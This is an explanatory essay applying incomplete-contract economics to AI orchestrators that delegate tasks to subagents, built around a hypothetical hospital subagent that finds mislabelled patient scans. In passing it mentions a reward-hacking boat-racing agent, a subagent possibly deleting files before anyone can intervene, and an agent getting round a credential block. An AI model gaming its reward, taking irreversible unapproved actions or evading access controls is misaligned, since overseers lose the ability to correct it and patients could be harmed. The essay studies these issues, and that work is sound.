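# Who holds residual control when AI agents direct other AI agents

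## AI agents that direct other agents, and the gaps in their instructions

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a general instruction, plans how to carry it out and does so with tools. It can run code, search and change files, send messages or spend money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites the instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. An instruction like that leaves the agent to decide nearly everything about how to carry it out.

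Agents now also take instructions from other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and instructs other agents, called subagents, to do the parts. One agent can be both, since a subagent may hand parts of its work to subagents of its own. A delegation chain is the sequence from a human through one or more agents to the agent that acts. The human principal is the person or organisation the whole chain works for.

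No instruction covers every situation, so someone or something has to decide what it leaves open. Economists call the right to make these decisions residual control. It is usually clear who holds this right when one employer directs one employee, but much less clear when a human's request has passed through several AI agents, each of which has reworded it for the next.

### How a delegation chain works

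In a hypothetical example, a hospital manager tells an orchestrator to cut the hospital's storage costs by 10% without disturbing clinical work. The example follows the steps of systems that developers can use today.

The orchestrator first splits the task. One part might cover duplicate files, another old backups, and a third data that nobody has opened for a long time. For each part, the orchestrator starts a subagent with an instruction written in ordinary language. Either the orchestrator or the developer who configured the system gives the subagent its tools, such as the ability to list, move or delete files. The subagents often work at the same time, and each returns a result. The orchestrator reads the results, may send a subagent back for more, and writes a single answer for the manager.

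OpenAI's documentation describes a current version of this, a multi-agent feature in beta for developers who build on GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. When a developer turns the feature on in a request, the model that receives the request becomes the root agent. It can create subagents, which can create their own, with no fixed limit on the depth of the tree. Every agent has the same six actions for managing the others: create a subagent with a first task, leave a message for an agent, assign more work, wait for updates, interrupt an agent, or list the whole tree with each agent's status. In one of OpenAI's samples, the root agent has three subagents check a proposed code change, one each for correctness, security and missing tests, and then reconciles their findings into one prioritised review.

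All agents in the tree run on the same model and have the same tools, so a subagent assigned to look for duplicate files could call any tool that the root agent could. OpenAI also gives every agent a standing instruction, which the developer can add to but cannot edit or remove. It describes the agents in the team as "equally intelligent and capable" and lets the root agent choose how much of its own conversation to pass on. The developer's application receives a record in which the messages between agents are encrypted. The developer can see that the root agent created a subagent, what name it chose and which agent wrote to which, but cannot read the root agent's instruction to the subagent.

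OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running on an unreleased model solved a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent each other 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine every second. A person reading one message every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about ten months to read them all.

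People still steered the work. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems, and prompted groups with insights that Codex, the company's coding agent, had gathered from other groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI describes groups whose members could message one another and does not mention a hierarchy of orchestrators and subagents. The case is therefore evidence of how many agents can work on one human request, but not of how long a delegation chain can get.

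### Why instructions have gaps

The main argument comes from a paper that predates today's agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the reward function, which assigns a value to everything an agent might do in every state of the world. Training pushes the agent towards high values. Designers want the function to match what they care about, and it may do so in the circumstances they had in mind but can go badly wrong in others. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

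Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract, so designers should expect misspecification and plan for it. The ideal way to align an agent with a principal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people routinely cannot write one, so real contracts do not settle what to do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that blaming careless design misses the interesting cases.

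A written instruction to a language model is not a reward function, since the model has already learned a great deal in training, but the argument still applies. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends it to language models. The reasons for incompleteness are easy to see in the hospital manager's one sentence.

The most obvious reason instructions have gaps is that people do not think of everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Similarly, a designer may specify a task as "get coffee" when the full task is to get coffee without hurting anyone in the break room.

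Instructions also have gaps because writing them takes time and effort. Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008) models parties who use rules of thumb and leave contracts incomplete because it takes effort to think about contingencies and draft terms for them. A manager who decided in advance how to handle every type of file would already have done most of the job. Long instructions can also work worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' performance could drop by 19% as more requirements were added to the prompt. That figure is probably too high for current systems, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and a smaller one had the largest drop.

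Some terms are hard to check however much effort goes into them. Economists call a condition non-contractible if nobody can observe it, verify it at reasonable cost or describe it without ambiguity. "Without disturbing clinical work" is one such condition. The loss of a file may disturb clinical work only if a certain patient falls ill again three years later. Stanczak and colleagues make the same point about a rule of "no harmful bias", since the meanings of "harmful" and "bias" both depend on context.

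People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The manager might prefer to see what the agents find before deciding.

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that difficulty in foreseeing or describing events need not prevent an optimal contract, provided the parties can put probabilities on their possible payoffs. The manager, for example, cannot predict every odd file the agents will come across, but can predict that some deletions will be expensive mistakes, and could tell the agents to stop before any step that might cost more than a certain sum. The manager would not have to describe each surprise in advance, but the agents would still have to recognise an expensive case when they met one.

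### What fills the gaps between people

People work under incomplete contracts all the time, mostly without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Someone then puts a vase of water in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function has no penalty for doing so. A person hired to do the same job, under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases, would walk around the vase.

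A human contract, by contrast, has implied terms as well as written ones. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, damage their reputation or feel ashamed. Community norms support these expectations, as do the courts, which supply missing terms when the parties disagree. Both sides know when they sign that a fairly neutral and predictable process will fill any gap. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, this knowledge is what makes it rational to sign an incomplete contract.

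Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider loading a list of norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer about the vase changes with the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, the answer may change again. The worker has to predict what this particular community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need machines that can do the same. Seven years later, Hadfield and Koh still treated it as an open question how to build agents that fill gaps through shared norms, as colleagues in a firm do, and when an agent should refrain from acting and defer to a human.

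Language models have become good, though unevenly, at guessing what people left out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task, left half of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met the omitted ones anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather.

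Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested newer models on real contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a dispute that the term would settle, and asked readers to pick the right outcome from four. Across three contracts lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers about 59%, and six language models 88%. In a further set of 119 recent contracts the same models scored 93.6% where the hidden term followed legal or market convention, and 59.8% where it departed from convention. (A model did the sorting into conventional and unconventional, so Arbel and Hoffman treat that split as suggestive.)

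So a current model would very probably spare the vase. It is less reliable where local practice is unusual or the facts are not what they seem. The hidden terms in this kind of test also had a known answer, because the parties had agreed on them before the researchers covered them up. Arbel and Hoffman warn that the result reveals little about gaps on which the parties disagreed, or which they did not want an outsider to fill. Even a good guess at what someone would have wanted is not permission to act on it, just as a clerk who can predict a director's decisions has no right to sign for the director.

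### Why each layer can add gaps

In a delegation chain, the human writes the first instruction and agents write the rest. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build with its Claude models, a subagent normally starts without the parent agent's conversation. The parent passes down only the prompt it writes, so that prompt must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, which may shorten it further in its own answer. The human can therefore miss a decision that an agent made two layers down, even if that agent reported it.

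The manager's condition, "without disturbing clinical work", applies to the whole job, but a subagent doing one narrow part needs a rule it can apply to files. A sensible orchestrator might write "work only on volumes labelled non-clinical", a volume being a section of storage that the system treats as a single disk. This is easier to follow, but it is also a new incomplete contract with its own gap. It doesn't protect a clinical file on a mislabelled volume, which the manager's wording did, at least in spirit.

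Conditions can also be lost when instructions are rewritten. If, for illustration, each rewriting had a 95% chance of keeping a given condition, independently of the other rewritings, the condition would have about an 86% chance of surviving three of them.

Adding layers of agents does not always add gaps. An orchestrator that has inspected the storage system can write a more exact instruction than the manager could. Developers can also avoid some of the loss between layers by copying the conversation. OpenAI's feature lets a parent agent pass on its whole conversation, and Anthropic offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. Copying preserves the human's instructions but does not fill gaps in them. It also gives up one advantage that both companies see in subagents, which is that each can work without the clutter of the others' material.

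The gaps in an AI agent's instructions do not depend on a conflict of interest. The classic worry about human agents is that they want something the principal does not, such as an easier day or a larger department. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no such interests of its own, but that its decisions still diverge from what the principal would have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are less sure that artificial agents lack such interests. They expect a kind of strategic conflict between human and machine once the stated reward differs from the intended one.

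The contract experiment gives some reason to doubt that one agent will catch what another has missed. Arbel and Hoffman report that 15 of the 119 contracts accounted for about three quarters of all errors, and that all six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which seems to have reversed a usual default. Each model came from a different company, so agents that all run on one model, as in OpenAI's feature, probably share even more blind spots.

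### The unopened scans

At the hospital, the orchestrator has assigned one subagent to reduce the cost of the volumes labelled non-clinical, starting with the files that have gone unopened longest. The subagent can compress, move and delete files. On one volume it finds a large collection of patient scans that nobody has opened for seven years. These are clinical files, so the volume's label is wrong.

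The instructions don't settle whether the subagent should delete the scans. The manager asked for savings and no disturbance to clinical work but didn't mention scans, and the orchestrator asked for savings on this volume without mentioning deletion. The files have gone unused for seven years, which suggests that no clinician needs them, but because they are scans of patients, one might. The hospital may also have duties to keep such records that nobody in the chain has mentioned. The subagent could delete the scans, move them to cheaper storage, leave them alone, or report them to the orchestrator, which could decide itself or ask the manager. Each of these choices, including leaving the scans alone, fills the gap in the instructions in some way.

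Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from economics the point that someone needs the authority to decide what a contract leaves open. Who has the authority to decide what happens to the scans: the manager, someone else at the hospital, the orchestrator or the subagent? Who actually decides, given that only the subagent has looked at the files and it already has a tool that can delete them? And who is responsible if a patient comes back next year and the scans are gone?

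## Residual control rights

Economists would usually say that whoever owns the storage system has the right to decide what happens to the unopened scans. This answer comes from a theory of why firms buy one another, and only part of that theory applies to AI agents.

### Specific rights and residual rights

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which cover the decisions about an asset that the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover all other decisions about it. In the paper's simplest example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. Because the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether it goes ahead.

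Grossman and Hart define ownership by residual control rights. An owner may use an asset in any way, except where the owner has signed away the right or the government or someone else has taken it. This control is never absolute. For example, a firm that has pledged a machine as security for a loan may need the lender's permission to sell it.

Suppose the hospital owns its storage system. A law might require it to keep scans for a certain period, and it might sign a contract that lets a software company move files between disks. The hospital would still have the right to make every other decision about the scans, including decisions nobody had thought of when it bought the disks.

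Instead of buying an asset, people could try to list in a contract all the rights they might want over it. Grossman and Hart consider a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The plant could buy the specific right to choose which part of the mine its coal comes from, which would make sense if nothing else mattered. But many details of running a mine might matter, each in different circumstances, and buying the mine can be cheaper than listing them all. The purchase changes who decides the matters that the contract leaves out, and the buyer gains these rights only because the seller loses them. The contract itself is no more complete than before, and Grossman and Hart assume that the purchase changes neither what the parties can observe nor what it costs to write a clause.

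Most of the theory concerns assets, but Grossman and Hart also apply it to actions. An employer typically leaves many details of a job open and keeps the right to fill them in later. A customer who hires a contractor specifies the job more closely, and the contractor decides most of what remains. AI agents often receive instructions as loose as an employee's but fill in the details themselves, as a contractor would, even if nobody chose to give them that right.

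### Power over people who need the asset

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, explain how the owner of a machine gains power over the people who work on it without owning them. They treat ownership as a single right, the right to exclude others from using the asset. For example, the owner of a building decides who may enter it, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who may see it.

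Workers who need an asset to do their work productively will have to bargain with its owner later, so they have a reason to act partly in the owner's interest now. The owner can also dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer who buys a service from a separate firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

Hart and Moore give the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a rich customer would value at 240. The skill is worthless on any other boat, and nobody can write a long-term contract. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the cost of training, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, because other skippers are easy to find. The chef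 would then get half of 240, or 120, and so learns the cuisine.

This kind of power depends on being able to replace people. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, returns to the power plant and supposes that it buys the mine, but only one manager can run the mine. That manager can still demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal, so the plant gains little from the purchase. A hospital that owns its files but depends on one company's agents to manage them is in a similar position.

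### Control, income and accountability

The right to decide how an asset is used is different from the right to the income it produces. Hart and Moore point out that the two often go together but don't have to, since an owner can share profits by contract while keeping control. The hospital might promise the software company a fifth of whatever the storage project saves. The company would then gain financially if the scans were deleted but would have no right to delete them, while the manager might have that right and gain nothing either way.

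Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, is separate from both control and income. A modern hospital may own the disks that store its scans and still owe a patient an explanation for what it erased from them. Grossman and Hart cite an old definition by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which an owner answers to nobody else within the limits of public policy, but a hospital cannot treat scans that way. The owner of a small firm often has the control, the income and the accountability, and so has good reason to decide carefully. In a delegation chain, the three can easily belong to different parties.

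### The hold-up problem

Someone who has invested in a relationship may later have to accept poor terms from whoever controls an asset they need, which economists call the hold-up problem. Grossman and Hart's main result is that people who expect this problem invest less, even before any gap in the contract appears.

Suppose a software company can adapt its agents to a hospital's record system by building connectors, programs that let the agents read and change records. The work costs the company 6 and adds 10 to what the company and the hospital can earn together, so it is worth doing. They can't describe the work well enough to put it in a contract, so they bargain after the company has finished and split the gain from agreeing evenly. Each side's outside option is what it would earn if they failed to agree, and the hospital's is zero.

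If the hospital owns the connectors, it can lock the company out, so the company has no outside option either. The whole 10 then depends on an agreement, and the company gets 5. That is less than the 6 it would spend to build the connectors, so it doesn't build them.

Now suppose the company owns the connectors and could earn 8 by using them elsewhere. Agreeing with the hospital adds only 2 to that. The company gets its 8 plus half of the 2, or 9. That leaves it 3 ahead after costs, so it builds the connectors.

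The company reaches an agreement with the hospital and never uses its outside option of 8, which matters only because it increases the company's share. With these numbers, the company gets 5 plus half of its outside option, so it would invest with any outside option above 2. The hospital is better off too. It gets 1, whereas it got nothing when it had ownership of the connectors, because nobody built them.

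Ownership by the company has a drawback if the hospital also needs to invest. Suppose the hospital could train its staff, again at a cost of 6 and for a joint gain of 10, and that the training would be worth 8 to the hospital alone if it controlled the connectors. Whichever side owned the connectors would then invest, and the other would not, because it would spend 6 to get 5. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should own everything when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that separate ownership is better when both investments matter somewhat.

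A better contract can sometimes remove the problem. Hart notes that a mine could pay a power plant in advance to locate next to it, because anyone can check where the plant stands, but it is harder to check whether the plant has installed a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently. The hospital could likewise pay for the connectors in advance if both sides could specify what counts as a good connector.

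Grossman and Hart compare their theory with evidence from the American insurance industry, where either the insurer or the salesperson may own the list of clients. They predict that salespeople will own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort. Salespeople who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance. In life insurance, where policies run longer and customers switch less, the share was about 12%. This difference fits the prediction, but it is a correlation, and Grossman and Hart discuss a rival explanation based on who pays for advertising.

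The theory's predictions can also change radically under a different bargaining rule, according to work by David de Meza and Ben Lockwood that Moore cites in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*. Under one such rule, an outside option counts only if it is worth more than an even split. A software company with an outside option of 4 would get 7 under the original rule and invest, but under this one it would get 5 and not invest. Moore also thinks the theory puts too much weight on investment. Looking around the world, he suspects that bad decisions made after the gap appears do even more harm.

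### Which premises hold for AI agents

The definition of residual control requires only a decision that a contract or instruction leaves open and a rule about who may make it. It therefore applies to the scans regardless of what kind of thing a subagent is.

Under Grossman and Hart's rule, the owner decides. Software agents own nothing, so neither the orchestrator nor the subagent can have a residual right of its own, although the hospital may have allowed them to exercise some of its rights. Having a tool that can delete files does not mean the subagent has a right to delete them.

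The incentive argument does not fit the agents, because it depends on parties investing for private gain. A subagent doesn't study the hospital's filing system in the hope of better terms next year, or avoid studying it for fear that the orchestrator will take the profit. The way a company trained an agent may still lead it to pursue something its principal doesn't want, but a larger share of the proceeds would not correct that.

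The argument does apply to the people and firms that supply, use and supervise the agents. A hospital may hesitate to reorganise its work around one company's orchestrator if the company could later raise its price. The company may hesitate to adapt the orchestrator to a hospital that could lock it out. Employees may not want to spend months learning to supervise a system that their employer could replace.

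Hart and Moore's workers try to please the owner because they want future access. By contrast, the owner can stop an AI agent by excluding it, whether or not it wants anything, because without a valid password it can't open the files unless it finds a way round the block. The threat of exclusion, however, does not by itself give the agent a reason to choose well.

AI models also blur the theory's line between people, who make decisions, and things, which people own. Moore stresses that a person's skills always remain that person's own, which is why an owner's power over workers is indirect. But a company can own an AI model that makes decisions. A hospital that ran a model on its own computers would control both the files and the skill that manages them. Moore also calls it a hard fact of life that two parties cannot both control the same asset. That is true of a printing press, but two hospitals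 can each run and modify their own copy of a published model.

Grossman and Hart's premise that fails most seriously is that, once a gap in the contract appears, both sides see it and renegotiate at no cost. They then always reach the best joint decision, so ownership affects only the earlier investments and how the gains are split. The subagent, however, could delete the scans before the manager knew there was anything to discuss. Grossman and Hart accept that when something gets in the way of renegotiation, residual control affects the size of the gains as well as their division. Such obstacles are probably normal for fast-moving agents. Control over the scans then affects whether they survive as well as who profits from them.

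*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar point about personal data. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, whoever valued a right most would end up with it, no matter who had it first. But nobody can bargain with the millions of people in a large dataset, so the outcome depends on who starts with the right. If the firm holding the data decides on unforeseen uses, it may exploit them at other people's expense. If individuals decide, they get tired of consent requests and may refuse by default. The United States leans towards letting firms decide, while European and Indian law leans towards individuals. The scans present the same choice, since the hospital can decide quickly but the patients would bear much of the loss.

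### Who controls what an agent needs

One can apply Hart and Moore's test to an AI agent by asking who could withhold each thing the agent needs. The table below extends their reasoning, which long predates such agents, to a typical arrangement in which the hospital uses a model through an AI company's online service.

| What the agent needs | Who can usually withhold it | What they can decide as a result |
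|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves | The AI company, or anyone with a copy if the company has published them | Which version runs, and whether to change or withdraw it |
| Compute: the processors that run the model | The AI company or its cloud provider | Whether the agents run, and how many |
| Accounts on the storage and record systems | The hospital and the companies that supply those systems | Whether software may use the account at all |
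| Credentials: the passwords and keys by which a system recognises an agent | The hospital's administrators | Which files an agent can reach, and for how long |

No single party controls all four. The hospital can cancel the subagent's credentials, but it can't stop the AI company from replacing the model with one that handles old files differently. The AI company can switch the model off, but that doesn't give it the right to decide what happens to the scans.

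Hart and Moore argue that assets which are useless without each other should have one owner, because separate owners can each hold up the work. In the yacht example, it never makes sense for the chef to own the galley while the skipper owns the hull. By the same reasoning, the hospital should run the model itself. But that would cost money and limit the hospital to models whose weights it could obtain. Divided control is also safer in one way that the theory leaves out, because several parties can each stop an agent that is doing damage.

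### Delegation rights on digital platforms

The accounts row of the table is already disputed. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether someone who may use an online account by hand may also choose an AI agent to use it for them. They call this a delegation right and define it narrowly. The account holder keeps the account and can withdraw the delegation at any time. The agent may do only what the account holder could do, and the right concerns how someone uses an account, not whether they may have one.

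Their model has three parties: a user, a company that provides an agent, and a platform. Each invests before they bargain. The user sets up and monitors tasks, the provider adapts the agent to the platform and makes it safer, and the platform improves its security and infrastructure. Using an agent creates value for all three, but it also creates risks, such as fraud or leaks of other people's data. These risks fall as the provider invests more.

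Zhang and Xu compare three regimes. Under platform control, the platform may block any agent. Under user control, it must accept an agent the user has authorised. Under certified delegation, it must accept an authorised agent that meets a safety standard and may refuse one that doesn't.

The parties divide the gains according to the Shapley value, which pays each one its average contribution over every order in which the three could join. Suppose all three together can earn 12, the user and platform 6 without the provider, and the provider and platform 3 without the user. Nobody earns anything alone. Under platform control, the user and provider can earn nothing without the platform, and the Shapley value gives the user 4, the provider 2.5 and the platform 5.5. If user control lets the user and provider earn 3 without the platform, the total stays at 12, but the user gets 4.5, the provider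 3 and the platform 4.5. The platform's share falls because the other two lose less if it refuses to cooperate.

Zhang and Xu show that platform control discourages investment by the user and the provider, since the platform can threaten to block the agent once they have invested. User control reduces this hold-up, but the provider still bears only part of the harm its agent may do to others, so it invests too little in safety. Neither regime is always better. User control suits settings such as online shopping, where most of the value comes from the user and the agent. The case for platform control is stronger in private messaging, where an agent can read what other people have written.

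A simulation illustrates the argument. In its ideal case, where everyone invests the amount that is best for the group, the provider invests 1.89.

| Regime | Provider's investment | Shortfall from ideal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Taking the veto away from the platform accounts for only two percentage points of the improvement. Most of the rest seems to come from the safety standard, which sets a minimum level of investment. The model makes this look easier than it would be, because it uses a single number for everything the provider invests, so money spent on meeting a safety standard automatically makes the agent better at its job. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also find that the best standard is stricter than the provider would choose to meet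 for its own benefit, so certification might need subsidies or other support.

Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. In all 14 variations of the model, the provider invested less under platform control than under user control. Certified delegation performed best in 13 of them, but the best standard moved in the expected direction as risk rose in only 11.

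The published figures also contain a mistake. In the ideal case, the paper reports welfare of 10.90, but its reported output of 12.39 minus the listed risk and investment costs is only about 6.5. The model's own formula gives output of about 16.8, which brings welfare close to 10.90 and leaves the three regimes in the same order, so the error is probably in the output figures. The robustness section also still contains a drafting note about making a table match the simulation code "before submission". The simulation is best read as a worked example, and the argument about bargaining does not depend on it.

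The model covers control over the use of accounts. It has one provider, whose agent works for a user, and no agent that directs other agents. It could help explain whether a storage company should be able to shut out the hospital's agents, but it does not address which of those agents, if any, may decide about the scans.

### The dispute over the theory's foundations

In the hold-up example, the company and the hospital cannot describe the connectors in advance, yet the company can work out that it will get 5 under one arrangement and 9 under the other. Maskin and Tirole object to the theory on the grounds that people who can forecast their payoffs this well can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The difficulty is getting everyone to report those payoffs honestly.

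Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, shows how a contract might do this. A seller invests in making a product more valuable to a buyer, and the buyer invests in lowering the seller's production costs. Neither can describe the product in advance, and no court can check its value or cost. The contract has the following steps:

1. The buyer announces what the product is worth, and the seller announces what it costs to make.
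2. Either side can challenge the other's announcement. The challenged party pays a fine and then chooses between two deals, designed so that an honest party would prefer one and a liar the other.
3. If the choice exposes a lie, the challenge succeeds. If it doesn't, the challenger pays a fine twice as large.
4. If nobody challenges, the seller delivers the product at a price based on the two announcements.

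Each party expects a challenge only if it lies, so both tell the truth. The price then rewards each side for the full value of its own investment, so both invest the right amount. This solves the hold-up problem without anyone having to own a particular asset.

Maskin and Tirole prove a general version, sometimes called the irrelevance theorem because describing future events turns out not to matter. It requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate. It also requires, roughly, that the best contract treat two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect what the parties want. Maskin and Tirole find that most models in the field satisfy this second condition.

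Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. According to Maskin, their reply, like related work by Ilya Segal, depends on the parties being unable to rule out renegotiation. Renegotiation can undermine the double fine. The fine can't go to the challenged party, who would then have a reason to make even a valid challenge fail, so it has to go to an outsider. But just before paying the outsider, the two parties would do better to cancel the fine and share the money, which can once again give the challenged party a reason to lie. In Hart and Moore's and Segal's models, which have a vast number of possible situations, such schemes leave the parties no better off than having no contract.

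Maskin answers that this objection depends on the parties being indifferent to risk. He replaces the double fine with a coin toss that decides whether the challenger pays the other party a large sum or receives the same sum from them. A challenger who dislikes risk wants to avoid the toss, but the other party gains nothing from it on average. If the stakes are large enough, the threat of the toss works even when the parties can renegotiate.

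Neither side has fully won this argument. Tirole (1999) also sees a tension between assuming that people are fully rational and assuming that they can't write complete contracts. He argues that a theory of complete contracts may be able to explain ownership and authority too. Maskin offers his contract as a teaching device, not a description of real contracts. He concedes that real people may be unable to forecast their payoffs so well, and that their limited rationality could explain why contracts have gaps. Moore, writing 15 years after his reply with Hart, admits that economists still have no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete.

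The objection challenges the theory's explanation of why ownership matters but leaves the definition of residual control intact. It is also weaker inside a delegation chain than between firms. Maskin's contract works only if both parties fear losing money and know what the result is worth by the time they carry it out. A subagent has no money to lose, and the hospital may not learn what a scan was worth until a patient returns. The hospital and its software company come closer to meeting these conditions. Maskin notes that real arrangements such as auctions and options often follow similar logic, so the two could perhaps agree on an option to buy the connectors at a set price instead of deciding at the start who will own them.

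## Authority lent down a chain of agents

The hospital owns its storage system, so it has the right to decide about the scans, and it can let an orchestrator exercise part of that right. This does not necessarily mean the orchestrator can pass that authority to a subagent when it assigns a task. Economists have studied a similar problem in firms, where owners delegate decisions to managers, who delegate some of them to their staff. OpenAI has also written rules for its own models about passing on authority.

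### What a worker accepts

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) says that a worker accepts an employer's authority by letting the employer choose the worker's tasks within an agreed range, which he calls the area of acceptance. An employment contract sets a wage and an area of acceptance, whereas a sales contract sets a price for one specific job.

Simon assumes that the two sides agree on a wage before the employer knows which task will be most useful, and that the employer picks the task later. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to need a technician to sort files or to repair disks. The task it needs will be worth 10 and the other 2. The technician's effort is valued at 3 for sorting and 4 for repairs. A sales contract that commits the technician to sorting is worth 6 on average, which leaves 3 after subtracting the effort. Under an employment contract, the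 hospital waits to choose the task and always gets 10. The effort averages 3.5, which leaves 6.5 for the two sides to share. Simon concludes that employment makes sense when the employer is unsure what it will need and the worker doesn't much mind which task comes up.

The area still needs a boundary because, once the employer and worker have agreed on a wage, the employer gains from ordering anything useful, however unpleasant it is for the worker.

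This explanation of the boundary doesn't fit AI agents, which receive no wage. The definition is still useful, because an agent also accepts some orders and refuses others, depending on how a company trained it and what its developer told it. In a chain, each agent has its own area of acceptance. Simon's model has only one employer and one worker, so it gives no reason why a subagent's area should fit inside the orchestrator's.

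### Decisions on loan

In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, therefore stays at the top of the firm, and no contract within the firm can transfer it. A boss can promise to accept a subordinate's decisions, but the promise lasts only as long as the boss has an interest in keeping it, so subordinates hold their decision rights on loan.

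In the model, as summarized online in *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)* (2010), the boss pays the subordinate, who puts effort into looking for a project. If the subordinate finds one that benefits them personally, they may recommend it, and the boss then accepts or rejects it. If the boss rejects every project that is bad for the boss, the subordinate has less reason to search. Promising to accept every project gets more effort, but the boss will sometimes want to break the promise when a project is bad. If the boss breaks it, the subordinate won't believe the promise again.

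Suppose the boss earns an average of 5 a year by delegating and 3 by judging every project, and a bad project costs 10. Accepting the bad project preserves the extra 2 a year, which is worth 20 at an interest rate of 10%, so the boss keeps the promise to delegate. At 25% it is worth only 8, and the boss breaks the promise. The condition comes from *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)*, but the numbers are illustrative. A boss who can see that a particular project is bad is more tempted to break the promise than one who can't tell.

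The idea of a loan suits AI agents well. The manager lends authority to the orchestrator, which lends some of it to the subagent, and the manager can revoke both loans. The promise not to overrule matters much less, because a subagent doesn't put in less effort after someone overrules it. The premise that the boss can always overturn a decision is harder to apply, because in the model nothing happens until the boss accepts a project, whereas a subagent can act before anyone approves.

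### The most senior party with an idea

Hart and Moore (2005), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, ask how an owner should rank the people who share authority over an asset. Owners have the right to make every decision but not the time, so they delegate to subordinates, who also lack time and delegate further. Each asset has a chain of command, a ranked list of people, and the most senior person on the list who has an idea about how to use the asset decides.

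The model leaves out conflicts of interest and assumes everyone respects the ranking. Coordinators look for ideas that use several assets together, while specialists look at one asset each. Hart and Moore find that coordinators should usually rank above specialists, because broad ideas are rarer and so take few turns away from the people below.

Suppose a coordinator has a 20% chance of an idea worth 10 that uses two storage volumes together, and each volume has a specialist with an 80% chance of an idea worth 4. Together, the specialists' ideas are worth 6.4 on average. If the coordinator ranks first, it contributes an average of 2, and the specialists get a turn the 80% of the time it has no idea, so the average result is about 7.1. If the specialists rank first, the coordinator gets a turn only the 4% of the time neither specialist has an idea, and the average result is about 6.5.

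In this model, a decision passes down the ranks until it reaches someone with a proposal. The manager has never thought about the scans and the orchestrator knows only the volume's label, so the choice would fall to the subagent that found them. But a manager with no proposal for the scans might still want someone to ask before deleting them, and the model doesn't account for that. The model also depends on senior people often having nothing to propose. A language model can produce a proposal about almost anything, so an orchestrator that ranked above its subagents might decide what to do with every file without using what they had learned by opening them.

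### OpenAI's written allocation of authority

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company announced the newest version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

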